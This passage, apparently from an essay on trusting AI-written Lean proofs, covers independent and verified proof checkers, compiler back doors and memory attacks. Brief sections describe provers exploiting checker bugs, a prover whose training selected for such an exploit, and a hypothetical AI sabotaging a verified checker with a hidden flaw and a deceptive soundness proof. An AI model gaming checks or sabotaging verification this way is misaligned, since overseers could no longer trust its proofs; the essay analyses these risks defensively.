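Comparing teams would also give a rough estimate of how many bugs remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. If two teams independently find n₁ and n₂ bugs, and m of those are the same, then

```text
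total number of bugs  ≈  n₁ × n₂ / m
```

If one team finds 6 bugs, the other finds 5, and 3 of these are the same, the estimated total is 10. The teams have found 8 different bugs, so an estimated 2 remain. If they have only 1 bug in common, the estimate rises to 30, of which they have found 10. The method assumes that all bugs are about equally easy to find. Models trained on similar text probably miss similar bugs, so their findings will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

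We can't get these figures from the public record. Hulin, Kumar and Selsam all reported different bugs, which suggests little overlap. But Lean's developers had published the repairs for Hulin's and Kumar's bugs before Selsam's became public, and the credit for a bug normally goes to whoever reports it first, so duplicates are rarely recorded, and failed searches even more rarely. If a laboratory spent a month looking for kernel bugs in Lean 4.34.0 and found none, that would be useful evidence, provided the laboratory also reported which model and how much computing power it had used. The evidence would be stronger if the laboratory also planted new bugs in a copy of the kernel and reported how many the model found.

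Developers would also need to know when each bug entered the code. According to Brossard, Kumar's bug affected every version of Lean 4, so fixing it left one fewer old bug. If later searches mostly find bugs in code written since the summer, then work on the kernel is introducing new bugs as old ones are fixed, and changing the kernel less often would help more than searching it harder.

No number of failed searches can show that a kernel has no bugs left. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that a kernel's soundness is a universal claim about a program. One accepted proof of `False` refutes that claim, but establishing it requires a proof that covers every possible input.

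How far a particular AI-written proof can be trusted depends on how the prover compares with the people and models that have already looked for bugs in the kernel. OpenAI's internal models were more capable than those available to the public, so their audit probably removed bugs that a public prover might otherwise have found. The audit provides much less assurance about a proof written by a stronger model, or by the same model after a far longer search than the audit.

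## Checking one proof with several independent checkers

A user who suspects that Lean's kernel has undiscovered bugs can run a second checker, written by someone else, on the same export file. An invalid proof must then pass both. Defenders of this approach say that people who work separately rarely make the same mistake, so few invalid proofs will pass every checker. Carneiro argued in 2024 that Lean needed to "bring back the external checkers" to make its claim to soundness satisfactory. After the false Collatz disproof in July 2026, Lean's developers promised to invest in more independent checkers.

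Engineers call this approach N-version programming: several teams write programs from the same specification, and the system compares their outputs. In the Airbus A310, two programs running on different processors controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Proof checking can be similarly cautious if a proof counts only when every checker accepts it, and a person investigates any disagreement. One correct checker is then enough to stop an invalid proof.

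### Errors that nobody intended

Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 of the invalid proofs that honest authors and buggy tactics produce. The chance that both accept the same one is

```text
P(1 and 2 accept)  =  P(1 accepts) × P(2 accepts, given that 1 does)
```

If the checkers fail independently, the last factor is also 1 in 1,000, and one invalid proof in a million passes both. If checker 2 instead accepts a tenth of the invalid proofs that checker 1 accepts, one in 10,000 passes both.

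*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

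Knight and Leveson ran the finished programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of an extensively tested 28th program. The students' programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But they often failed together:

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
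| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, this would have happened on about 127 inputs. Three or more programs failed on 704 inputs, where independent failures would have led to fewer than one.

Sharing a university doesn't explain why the students' programs failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of those too, although the Irvine program failed on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs overall. If these had been proof checkers, which only answer yes or no, both would have given the same wrong answer each time, so using the Irvine program to check the Virginia one would have caught none of its errors.

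About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of those cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people get them wrong in the same way. Another possibility was that testing removes each programmer's individual slips and leaves the subtle mistakes that many people make. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the common failures partly to programmers reading an ambiguous specification in the same way, but Knight and Leveson thought none of the common faults came from an ambiguity. If they were right, a clearer specification would not have prevented those faults.

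The experiment covered one problem and short programs, of 327 to 1,004 lines. Supporters of N-version programming disputed it, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They concluded that several versions may still help, but by less than the independence calculation predicts. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment on the same problem with programs written by 23 AI models in three languages, and found that combining versions improved reliability on average. The students' results also support requiring every program to agree. No input made more than eight of the 27 programs fail, so on every input any nine programs would have included at least one that gave the right answer.

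When failures have to be extremely rare, testing cannot establish that checkers fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued this for aircraft software and similar systems in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. To be 95% confident that fewer than one invalid proof in a billion gets past both of two checkers, somebody would have to test them on three billion invalid proofs and find none that both accept.

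### An author who is looking for a way through

Failure rates matter much less when an attacker chooses the input. Let Aᵢ be the set of invalid proofs that checker i accepts. An attacker facing k checkers needs one proof that belongs to all of these sets, and such a proof exists only if

```text
A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₖ  ≠  ∅
```

The set of invalid proofs that every checker accepts may be so small that an honest author would almost never produce one by accident. But that protects users only if such proofs are also hard to find by deliberate search. If even one checker is sound, the set is empty however bad the other checkers are, which is why adding a verified checker is attractive.

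An invalid proof can pass every checker even if the checkers have different bugs, but the attacker needs a single invalid step that exploits a bug in each one, as in the Collatz proof. Putting a separate exploit for each checker into one file won't work, because if one part exploits a bug in Lean's kernel and another exploits a bug in Nanoda, each checker will reject the part aimed at the other.

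Some bugs are easier than others to combine into one proof that fools two checkers. If one checker never examines part of a declaration, an attacker can put anything there, including whatever the other checker wrongly accepts. A bug that makes a particular calculation come out wrong is harder to combine, because the other checker will usually do the calculation correctly and reject the proof. So two checkers with one missing check each may offer less protection than two checkers with several faulty calculations each.

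Testing the checkers separately does not reveal such combinations. Before the July repairs, Nanoda would have rejected a simple proof that exploited Lean's bug, and Lean would probably have rejected one that exploited Nanoda's. Anyone comparing these results would have concluded that the two checkers protected each other.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that Breitner announced in January 2026, is the most systematic comparison of Lean's checkers. It runs every checker on the same collection of export files. It had five checkers in late February and 36 by late November. Thirteen of the 36 are written in Rust and seven in Lean, and the rest include programs in Haskell, COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. Several of the 36 are variants of one another.

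In November the collection contained 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases where either answer is acceptable. The Arena ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, and then by how fast they check Mathlib. A checker can decline a test that uses a feature it doesn't support, and crashes and timeouts also count as declining. A checker can therefore avoid accepting invalid proofs by declining most tests.

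Eleven checkers, including Lean's official kernel, accepted every valid proof and rejected every invalid one among the 247 proofs. Nanoda rejected every invalid proof but declined two valid ones. Nine checkers accepted at least one invalid proof.

A perfect score shows that a checker avoids the mistakes people have written tests for, not that it is sound. In February, *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026) reported that the three complete kernels (the official one, Lean4Lean and Nanoda) had each passed all the tests, though not all at the same time. The official kernel had Kumar's bug throughout, but nobody had written a test for it. The tests are also public, so developers can fix exactly the errors the tests detect. This is useful, but it makes the score less informative about other errors.

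The tests are still valuable. Writing them exposed faults in two external checkers, and each new test can catch faults in every checker that runs it. Breitner also wrote a deliberately simple kernel for part of Lean's logic and promised a drink to anyone who found a hole in it, since each hole would reveal a missing test.

Running many checkers takes fairly little computing time. By the Arena's measurements, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, and the fastest checker takes 63 seconds. Running all eleven checkers with perfect scores would take about three hours in total.

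### What the checkers have in common

The results also show that checkers that seem very different can accept the same invalid proof. Six checkers, written in five languages and, judging by their names, coming from four projects, all accept a test called `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested`. The test's name refers to recursors for nested types, the area where Lean's own kernel had several of its bugs. This fits Knight and Leveson's suggestion that separate programmers make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

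Copied code is a more direct cause of shared bugs, as when Lean4Lean shared Kumar's bug with the official kernel. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* page calls Lean4Lean "not really an independent implementation". Sonanoda started as a copy of Nanoda with a faster way of comparing expressions that contain proofs. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* page describes it as experimental. Sonanoda may have new bugs in the faster code, and it also has any bugs in the code it copied, unless its developer has fixed them. Running both checkers gives little more assurance than running Nanoda alone.

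Checkers can also come to behave alike without copying code, because Lean has no full specification separate from its official kernel. In January, Nanoda accepted theorems whose statements were not propositions, while the official kernel rejected them. James Hanson doubted that this mattered. Breitner agreed that nobody could use it to prove `False`, but thought it best for checkers to accept and reject the same things. Nanoda's author, Chris Bailey, added the missing check within half an hour. The official kernel was stricter here, so copying its behaviour did no harm. If a developer instead relaxes a check to match the official kernel, and the kernel is wrong, both checkers end up with the same bug.

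The programming language mainly affects errors below the level of the logic, such as the overflow in Lean's runtime, which a checker written in Lean might share. The choice of language does not prevent mistakes in the algorithm. Nanoda, which is written in Rust, still accepted a false proof built on another of Selsam's bugs.

All the checkers in the Arena read the same export format. If the exporter writes out the wrong statement, every checker will check a proof of that wrong statement. The exported file also contains information that a checker could compute itself, such as a recursor's computation rules. If several checkers use this information without verifying it, an attacker can mislead all of them by falsifying it. Kiota, a checker written in Rust, avoids this by recomputing those rules, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* page.

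Shared tests remove known mistakes from every checker, so fewer false proofs can get past all of them. But the remaining bugs then tend to be in the same untested places. The checkers fail less often, though a larger proportion of their remaining failures may be ones they have in common. Similarly, published bug reports let developers repair their checkers, but they also show attackers how to fool any user who hasn't installed the repairs.

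All 36 checkers implement Lean's logic, so none of them would protect users if the rules of that logic were inconsistent.

### Moving the proof to another logic

To guard against that possibility, a user can translate the proof into a different logic and check it there. For instance, a translator could interpret Lean's types as sets and turn the proof into a derivation in set theory, which a Metamath checker could then verify. That checker is so simple that most of the bugs in this summer's reports have no counterpart in it.

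People have to confirm that the translated statement and definitions mean the same as the originals, but they don't have to trust the translator with the proof, because the other system's checker examines the translated proof. The statement and definitions are much less to read than the proof, but comparing them with the originals is still difficult, because a definition that is short in Lean may become long and unfamiliar in set theory.

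The translator must also construct each of Lean's data types from sets and prove that its recursor obeys the stated rules. If it saved work by asserting the type's existence and the recursor's rules as axioms, a type such as `Bad`, which violates the positivity condition, would bring its contradiction into the other logic, and the checker there would correctly accept a proof of `False`.

That makes translation laborious. The translated proof also has to spell out the steps that Lean's kernel performs automatically, so a single built-in operation may become thousands of lines. AI-written proofs are already very long, and some rely heavily on computation, so their translations could be too large to store or check. The target logic must also be strong enough to accommodate all of Lean's universes. Ordinary set theory needs additional axioms for this, which some sceptics might not accept.

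Rocq's logic is closer to Lean's, so translating proofs into it should be easier. But the similarity reduces the benefit of a second check, since Rocq's kernel has to handle universe levels and inductive types too.

Another option is to write the statement again in a different proof assistant and have an AI system prove it from scratch. This would not show that the original proof was valid, but most people care more about whether the theorem is true. This approach could take less work than translation if the AI can reuse the main ideas of the first proof. A person would still have to compare the two formal statements.

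### Secret checkers

An attacker who can run the checkers privately can try proof after proof and submit only one that passes them all. Even if only one attempt in a million gets past every checker, a long enough search will probably find one. If the attacker had to submit every attempt, nearly all would fail in public, and somebody would probably notice long before one succeeded.

If one of the checkers is secret, an attacker can still find a proof that passes the public checkers, but can't test it against the secret one before submitting it. This could help the organiser of a prize, for example, who receives few submissions and can investigate every rejection. The secret checker doesn't need to be especially good. As long as the public checkers must also accept the proof, a bug in the secret checker can't let through a proof that they would reject.

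The benefit shrinks with each verdict the organiser reveals. An author who may resubmit without limit can learn what the secret checker accepts, just as a prover learns from a reward. For the same reason, a laboratory that trains a prover against Lean's kernel and Nanoda could leave a third checker out of the training and use it only on finished proofs. Training would then select for proofs that pass the first two checkers, but not directly for proofs that pass the third. The third checker can be public software, provided the model has no access to it. But if the laboratory keeps changing the training until the third checker stops rejecting proofs, it in effect adds that checker to the reward.

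People who build proof checkers mostly prefer openness, for good reasons. A sceptic can't rerun a secret checker, so its results persuade only those who trust its owner. Outsiders can't look for its bugs, and if a copy leaks, attackers can study a program that few friendly experts have examined. The Arena publishes its tests and lists which invalid proofs each checker accepts. Attackers can read that list too, but users can avoid the weak checkers and developers can repair them.

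Keeping a particular bug secret is easier to defend. The private reporting channel that Brossard wanted would give developers time to fix a checker before attackers learned how to fool it, and everyone could still inspect the checker's code.

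## Proving the checker itself correct

One sound checker is enough to stop an invalid proof. Tests can't show that a checker is sound, because they don't cover every input as a proof can. A verified checker comes with a machine-checked proof of its soundness, relative to stated assumptions. Researchers have worked towards such checkers since at least the 2000s, mostly for logics simpler than Lean's. In October 2026, Lean's developers announced that Lean now ships with two verified checkers.

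### The two forms of a soundness theorem

Let `accepts(d, S)` mean that the program accepts the file d as a proof of the formal statement S. A soundness theorem usually takes one of these forms:

```text
accepts(d, S)   implies   S is derivable in the logic
accepts(d, S)   implies   S is true in every model of the logic
```

A model interprets the logic's expressions as mathematical objects so that all the axioms and rules hold. For example, it might interpret each type as a set and the type's elements as members of that set.

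A theorem of the first form rules out missing checks and faulty shortcuts, such as the unchecked label behind the false Collatz disproof. It gives no protection if the rules themselves are inconsistent.

The second form covers the rules only if we also know that the logic has at least one model. An inconsistent logic has no models, so every statement, including `False`, is trivially true in all of them. Without knowing that a model exists, we can't conclude that the checker never accepts `False`.

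A program that rejects every file satisfies both forms, so developers must show separately that a verified checker accepts valid proofs. Most do this by running it on a large library.

### What such a theorem has to assume

Suppose Lean could prove, with no extra assumptions, that everything a checker accepts is true. Since `False` is not true, Lean could also prove that the checker never accepts it. If Lean could also prove that the checker accepts every derivation Lean's rules allow, Lean would have proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean can do that only if it is inconsistent. So anyone who proves such a checker sound in the second sense must assume something that Lean cannot prove.

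Theorems of the first form can avoid this, because they leave open whether the rules are consistent. Arithmetic is enough to prove that a program follows a given set of rules, even if the rules describe a far stronger logic.

John Harrison, who created HOL Light, dealt with the limit in two ways in *Towards Self-verification of HOL Light* (2006). HOL Light has an axiom of infinity, which asserts that an infinite set exists. He first removed that axiom from the logic he was studying, while keeping it in the HOL Light that checked his proof. He then restored it and added an axiom to the checking system that supplied a much larger infinite set:

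```text
HOL                       proves   HOL without infinity is consistent
HOL + a larger infinity   proves   HOL is consistent
```

In both cases, the system that checks the proof is stronger than the logic the proof is about.

For Lean, the stronger assumption comes from set theory. A cardinal number κ is inaccessible if it is uncountable, every set smaller than κ has fewer than κ subsets, and the union of fewer than κ sets, each smaller than κ, is also smaller than κ. The sets that can be built from the empty set in fewer than κ stages then satisfy all the axioms of ZFC, the standard set theory. Because these sets form a model of ZFC, ZFC cannot prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists, unless ZFC is inconsistent.

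In this picture, each of Lean's universes of data types becomes the collection of sets below some inaccessible cardinal. A true proposition becomes a set with exactly one member, which makes all its proofs equal, and a false one becomes the empty set. In earlier work, Carneiro used an interpretation of this kind to show that Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC stays consistent when we add, for every number n, the assumption that n inaccessible cardinals exist. A single Lean proof uses only finitely many universes, so it needs only finitely many of these cardinals.

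Conversely, Lean can construct models of these set theories in its own universes, so they are consistent if Lean's logic is. A sceptic who rejects inaccessible cardinals as inconsistent therefore has to reject Lean's logic too, whether or not its checker is verified. Lean could prove some restricted results without the assumption. If a theorem covered only proofs that use the first five universes, Lean could build the model in a higher one, much as Harrison did in his first result.

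Carneiro's original consistency proof was for Lean 3. Lean 4 added nested types to the kernel and a rule that makes any record equal to the one rebuilt from its fields. Carneiro says the old proof no longer applies directly because of these changes.

### Verified checkers for other proof assistants

Harrison's 2006 proof covered a detailed but imperfect model of HOL Light's core. It did not cover the principles of definition or the OCaml program that people run. Later projects extended the proof to levels closer to the machine.

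Jared Davis built Milawa, a prover for a logic of recursive functions, and described it in his 2009 dissertation. It starts with a simple checker that accepts only primitive steps. The user can then supply a more capable checker, along with a proof that every statement provable with the new checker was already provable with the old one. Once the old checker accepts that proof, Milawa switches to the new one. Davis repeated this through a series of increasingly capable checkers. If the first checker were unsound, the whole series could be. Magnus Myreen and Davis addressed this in 2014 by proving in HOL4, a separate proof assistant, that Milawa proves only true statements. Their theorem covers the machine code because they ran Milawa on a version of Lisp they had also verified.

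In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. LCF-style systems like HOL Light run users' programs alongside the kernel, so a correctness proof has to cover whatever those programs do. Candle's developers proved that every theorem the running program exports is valid in higher-order logic, and they used CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, to extend the result to machine code. This removes the need to trust the language's type checker to stop other code from forging theorems. The result still assumes a set theory strong enough to provide a model of the logic, and HOL4 checked the whole proof.

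The MetaRocq project (formerly MetaCoq) formalised Rocq's logic in Rocq and verified a type checker for it. The proof assumes normalisation, which means that computing any well-typed expression eventually stops. Normalisation implies consistency, because a proof of `False` would have to compute to a proof in some basic form, and `False` has none. Rocq therefore can't prove normalisation for its own logic, and the project adds it as an axiom. The project also needs this axiom to define the checker, because Rocq accepts a function only if it terminates.

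MetaRocq's researchers proved that their checker accepts everything the rules allow and nothing else. While working on the proof, they found a case where Rocq's official checker rejected valid input, and version 8.14 fixed it. But their first verified checker, published in 2020, left out the module system and template polymorphism, two features that had caused several of Rocq's critical bugs.

Carneiro's Metamath Zero is more minimal. Its logic is simple, its proofs spell out every step, and in 2019 its checker could verify Metamath's main library in under 200 milliseconds. Carneiro planned to have Metamath Zero check a proof that the checker's own machine code follows the rules, but that proof was not yet finished at the time. The theorem is of the first form, so it needs no large infinities.

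### Lean4Lean

Lean lacks some of the properties that made MetaRocq's approach work. Its definitional equality is undecidable, so nobody can prove that a complete checker for it always gives an answer. Carneiro began Lean4Lean anyway, combining a working checker with a formal account of Lean's rules and proofs that functions in the checker follow them. The checker handles all of Mathlib and runs between 20% and 50% slower than the official kernel.

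Those proofs cover some of the functions. Even writing the rules down involved choices. Carneiro's earlier account used two relations that refer to each other, one for "e has type α" and one for "e₁ and e₂ are equal". Lean4Lean has a single relation:

```text
Γ ⊢ e₁ ≡ e₂ : α     (given assumptions Γ, e₁ and e₂ are equal and have type α)
```

An expression then has type α if it equals itself at type α. Carneiro conjectures that this account is equivalent to the older one. He prefers the newer one because basic facts about it are easier to prove.

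Even unfinished, the attempt led Carneiro to a soundness bug in the official kernel, which Lean's developers fixed. But he describes inductive types as the largest remaining gap in the theory, and Kumar's bug was in that part. Lean4Lean's checker contained the bug too. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, says that finishing the verification of inductive types would have exposed it. That is believable, because somebody would have needed to prove that the label in the box had the right type, and the code performed no check that would support such a proof.

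A partly verified checker may therefore be no safer than an ordinary one against an attacker who targets the unverified part. By December 2026 there were rumours that the theory was complete, but that an AI had written the missing proofs and nobody had published them.

### con-leche and con-ron

The July bugs made waiting for Lean4Lean less attractive. Breitner, who works at Lean's organisation, the Lean FRO, was on leave at the time, and he tells the story in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). He first tried to build a *verifying* checker, which justifies each step of each proof as it goes, instead of a verified one, which needs a single proof about the program. On 30 July he asked Claude to modify Nanoda so that it would translate Lean's expressions into set theory while it ran. If `[e]` stands for the set that an expression e describes, the program had to produce two kinds of justification:

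```text
e reduces to e'   →   a proof that [e] = [e']
e has type t      →   a proof that [e] ∈ [t]
```

A small LCF-style kernel for set theory would check each one. After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use. Building and passing around all the set-theoretic statements took a lot of work. The program also had to repeat type checks. For example, to simplify `(fun x => b) a` by substituting `a` for `x`, it had to work out the types again even if it had already established that the whole expression belonged to a certain set, because that does not imply that `a` belongs to the function's domain. Breitner calls this overhead a "certification tax".

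He abandoned the experiment but kept a by-product, a tool that builds any inductive type in Lean out of five basic ones, including equality, pairs and the natural numbers. The tool also produces ordinary Lean proofs that the resulting recursor obeys its equations. If a checker can rely on such a construction, its soundness proof needs to cover only a few simple types, and not nested types, the part of Lean that had caused the most trouble.

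The checker that followed, con-leche, is the first kernel for Lean that is both written in Lean and proven consistent, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). The proof shows that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, similar to Carneiro's. Since `False` is empty in such a model, no accepted environment can contain a proof of it. This covers Lean's rules as well as con-leche's code, because inconsistent rules would have no model. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that the set theory is consistent.

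Claude (the Fable and Opus models) wrote both the program and the proof. De Moura says Breitner supervised it heavily, but does not detail what Breitner contributed by hand. The announcement came 11 weeks after Breitner first gave Claude instructions for the earlier experiment, whereas Lean4Lean had taken years. On Mathlib, Con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel, and with eight threads it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds.

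Con-ron is a Rust version of con-leche. Breitner had AI translate the program, then proved that con-ron refines con-leche's algorithm, meaning that it accepts nothing the algorithm would reject. The proof uses Aeneas, a tool that turns Rust code into a form that can be reasoned about in Lean. Because of this refinement, con-leche's theorem applies to con-ron too.

The projects differ most in how far down their proofs reach:

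| Project | Result | Proof assistant | Lowest layer covered | Main assumption or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison, 2006 | HOL Light's core rules are consistent and a model of the core follows them | HOL Light | A model of the program | A larger infinity, or a weaker logic |
| Milawa | Accepted statements are true | HOL4 | Machine code | HOL4's logic and kernel |
| Candle | Exported theorems are valid | HOL4 | Machine code | A strong enough set theory |
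| MetaRocq | The checker accepts exactly what the rules allow | Rocq | Source code | Normalisation |
| Metamath Zero | Accepted statements are derivable | Metamath Zero | Machine code | The 2019 proof was still a plan |
| Lean4Lean | Parts of the checker follow the rules | Lean | Source code | No published proof for inductive types |
| con-leche | Accepted environments have models | Lean | Source code | Consistency of the set theory |
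| con-ron | The Rust program refines con-leche's algorithm | Lean | Source code | The same, and a faithful translation by Aeneas |

In November, con-leche and con-ron accepted a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. According to Mint (2026), Lean's and Mathlib's organisations said at the time that both checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. That is a fair summary, but "cannot" depends on the last two columns of the table.

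De Moura's description also leaves out whether the theorem covers the code that reads an export file, and which axioms con-leche allows. Those details have to be checked in the formal statement. No environment with the axiom 2 + 2 = 5 has a model, so con-leche must reject at least some axioms that the official kernel would accept.

Lean's developers are also simplifying the kernel's logic, and each change can break the soundness proof. Breitner is updating con-leche and repairing its proof as they make these changes. Until he has done so for a given change, the theorem applies only to the older rules.

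### From the theorem to the running program

Proving a checker correct requires a formal description of its logic, and that description may be wrong. If Carneiro had stated one of Lean's rules too loosely, for example, a checker could follow the stated rule and still accept proofs that Lean's real rules forbid. Con-leche's theorem is less vulnerable to this kind of error because it requires every accepted environment to have a model, whatever the rules are. But it depends on the definition of a model. If that definition allowed every proposition to count as true, the theorem would be easy to prove and useless. A model must interpret Lean's natural numbers as the actual natural numbers and `False` as the empty set. People can confirm this by reading the definitions, which are much shorter than the proof.

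A checker's parser reads bytes and builds expressions from them. If the parser misreads 2 + 2 = 5 as 2 + 2 = 4, the checker can correctly accept a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 while its user believes it has confirmed 2 + 2 = 5. A correctness theorem that covers only expressions already in memory doesn't rule out this error.

The compiler then turns the source code into machine code. This matters a lot for con-leche because its theorem is about Lean functions as mathematical objects, not the compiled code. The short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem worked because a compiled library function gave a different answer from its mathematical definition. If con-leche used a function with a similar fault, the running program could be wrong even though its correctness proof was valid. De Moura acknowledges that the compiler, the runtime and the library for large numbers may all contain bugs.

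His answer is con-ron, which uses a different compiler and no Lean runtime. An attacker who exploits a fault in Lean's runtime, such as the reference count that overflowed, would therefore need a separate way past con-ron. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that the same bug exists in both checkers. He is probably right about accidental bugs, although Lean and Rust normally both generate machine code through the compiler library LLVM, and a fault there might affect both checkers. The two also share an algorithm, a soundness theorem and a definition of a model, so running both gives no extra protection against errors in those.

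Candle's theorem covers lower levels of the system than either, but it still assumes that its description of the processor's instructions is accurate and that the operating system loads the program and returns its output without altering them.

### Compilers that hide their own changes

An attacker can also tamper with a compiler, as Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The attacker first changes the compiler so that it inserts a back door whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code would notice this change, so the attacker adds a second one, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles its own source code. The attacker compiles this version and then restores the clean source code. From then on, the compiler inserts both changes into every new version of itself,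 even though they no longer appear in any source file.

An altered compiler could recognise a proof checker in the same way and compile it to accept one chosen false proof. Con-leche's source and soundness proof would be unchanged, so rereading or rechecking them would not expose the alteration.

David A. Wheeler developed a partial answer called diverse double-compiling, which he described in 2005 and expanded in a 2009 dissertation. It tests whether a compiler's executable matches its source code, using a second compiler from somewhere else:

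1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result should behave like the suspect compiler, though its machine code will differ.
2. Compile the same source code again, using the result of step 1.
3. Compare the result of step 2, byte for byte, with what the suspect compiler produces from its own source code.

If the source code is clean and the second compiler compiles it correctly, steps 1 and 2 produce a clean compiler. The compiler's output should depend only on its source code and input, so if the suspect compiler is unaltered, it will produce exactly the same file. If it has been altered, it will produce a different file unless the second compiler contains the same trap. The second compiler doesn't have to be good or fast, and it can contain traps that don't affect this compilation.

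The method works only if compilation is repeatable, with nothing like the date or a random number in the output. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source code, which may still contain bugs or a visible back door. Lean's compiler is also written in Lean, so the test would require a second Lean compiler. Con-ron partly avoids this problem because it isn't compiled with Lean's compiler, so an attacker would have to alter a Rust compiler as well.

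To close this gap, CakeML's developers instead had HOL4 carry out the compilation as a proof, so their theorem is about the specific machine code that results. A compromised compiler could not change that code without making it differ from the code in the theorem. It could still have altered HOL4 when compiling it, but the attacker would have had to anticipate that HOL4 would be used this way.

### Memory errors

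Even correct machine code can give wrong answers if an error changes the memory it uses. Cosmic rays, heat and worn components occasionally flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (2009), a study of Google's servers by Bianca Schroeder and colleagues, found that about a third of the machines had at least one memory error a year. Error-correcting memory, which servers normally use, repairs most of these errors.

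A random bit flip is unlikely to make the checker accept an invalid proof. Running the check again on another machine removes most of the remaining risk. Multiplying the probabilities is reasonable here, because a cosmic ray that hits one computer doesn't affect another. If a random fault had a one-in-a-billion chance of making one run wrongly accept a proof, the chance of this happening in two runs on separate machines would be about one in 10¹⁸. A design fault in a processor, like the Pentium's, could affect both runs, so the second machine should ideally have a different kind of chip.

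An attacker can make a memory error more likely to defeat a language's type system. In *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* (2003), Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel wrote a Java program that followed Java's rules but filled memory so that a single flipped bit would let it escape the type system about 70% of the time. They produced errors by heating the computer's memory. An LCF-style kernel relies on its language's type system in the same way. Candle's theorem doesn't rule out this attack because it assumes that memory keeps its contents.

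Heating the memory requires physical access to the computer, but in 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that software alone could cause errors. Reading the same rows of memory very rapidly disturbed neighbouring rows in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, an effect now known as Rowhammer. The attacker's code has to run on the machine, which is another reason to check an export file on a computer that has never compiled the author's source. An export file also influences how the checker uses memory, but much less directly than a program would.

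Lean 4.35.0 includes a defence against memory errors caused by software bugs. Its `lake check --paranoid` command runs a project's exported proofs through Nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche and con-ron. It also runs them through a variant of the official kernel designed to stop when it detects corrupted memory instead of silently giving a wrong answer. This variant might have stopped an exploit based on freed memory, but it doesn't protect against a faulty chip.

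### Is the argument circular?

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* raises the worry that it is circular for one computer to check another's work. It answers that people have written Lean's kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. The Collatz proof that passed two kernels weakens that answer. The worry is also greater for con-leche, because an AI wrote the soundness proof and the official kernel accepted it. Nobody has verified that kernel, and it had several soundness bugs that same summer. An unsound kernel could accept a proof of its own soundness, so it is unclear how much its acceptance of this proof should count.

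Con-leche's soundness proof helps because the official kernel now has to be right about only that proof. Without a verified checker, every new AI-written proof is another opportunity to exploit the kernel. If b, the chance that a search ends with the checker accepting an invalid proof, is 1 in 10,000 (an illustrative figure), the chance of this happening at least once in 1,000 independent searches is about 10%. For the soundness proof alone, it is 0.01%. Even if the soundness proof were invalid, con-leche might still be sound.

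The soundness proof also stays the same while people examine it. Anyone can check it with Nanoda and the Arena's other checkers, and recheck it whenever Lean's developers fix a bug in the official kernel. If the proof relied on that bug, the repaired kernel would reject it. Brossard's advice to recheck old proofs applies most to this one, because so many later verdicts depend on it.

Con-leche can also check its own soundness proof, but acceptance is weak evidence that the checker is sound. We would expect a sound checker to accept the proof, but an unsound one could also accept it because of its flaw. A rejection, however, would reveal a problem somewhere.

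If con-leche had a bug through an honest mistake and Claude tried to prove it sound, the theorem would be false. No valid proof would exist, and the attempt would get stuck at the faulty code. Claude could then get its proof accepted either by finding an unknown bug in the official kernel or by correcting con-leche, which is nearly always easier. People ordinarily find bugs this way during verification, as Carneiro did.

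A model that wanted to sabotage con-leche would have to hide a flaw in the program and cover it up with a soundness proof that exploits a separate flaw in the official kernel. That second flaw would also have to escape the other checkers and all later repairs. Breitner writes that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless asked to. DeepSeek's prover did exploit one, but the bug was in Lean's front end and training had selected for the exploit. Neither observation rules out sabotage by a stronger model. The concern isn't entirely far-fetched, because Claude now writes both large proofs and a checker that people use on them.

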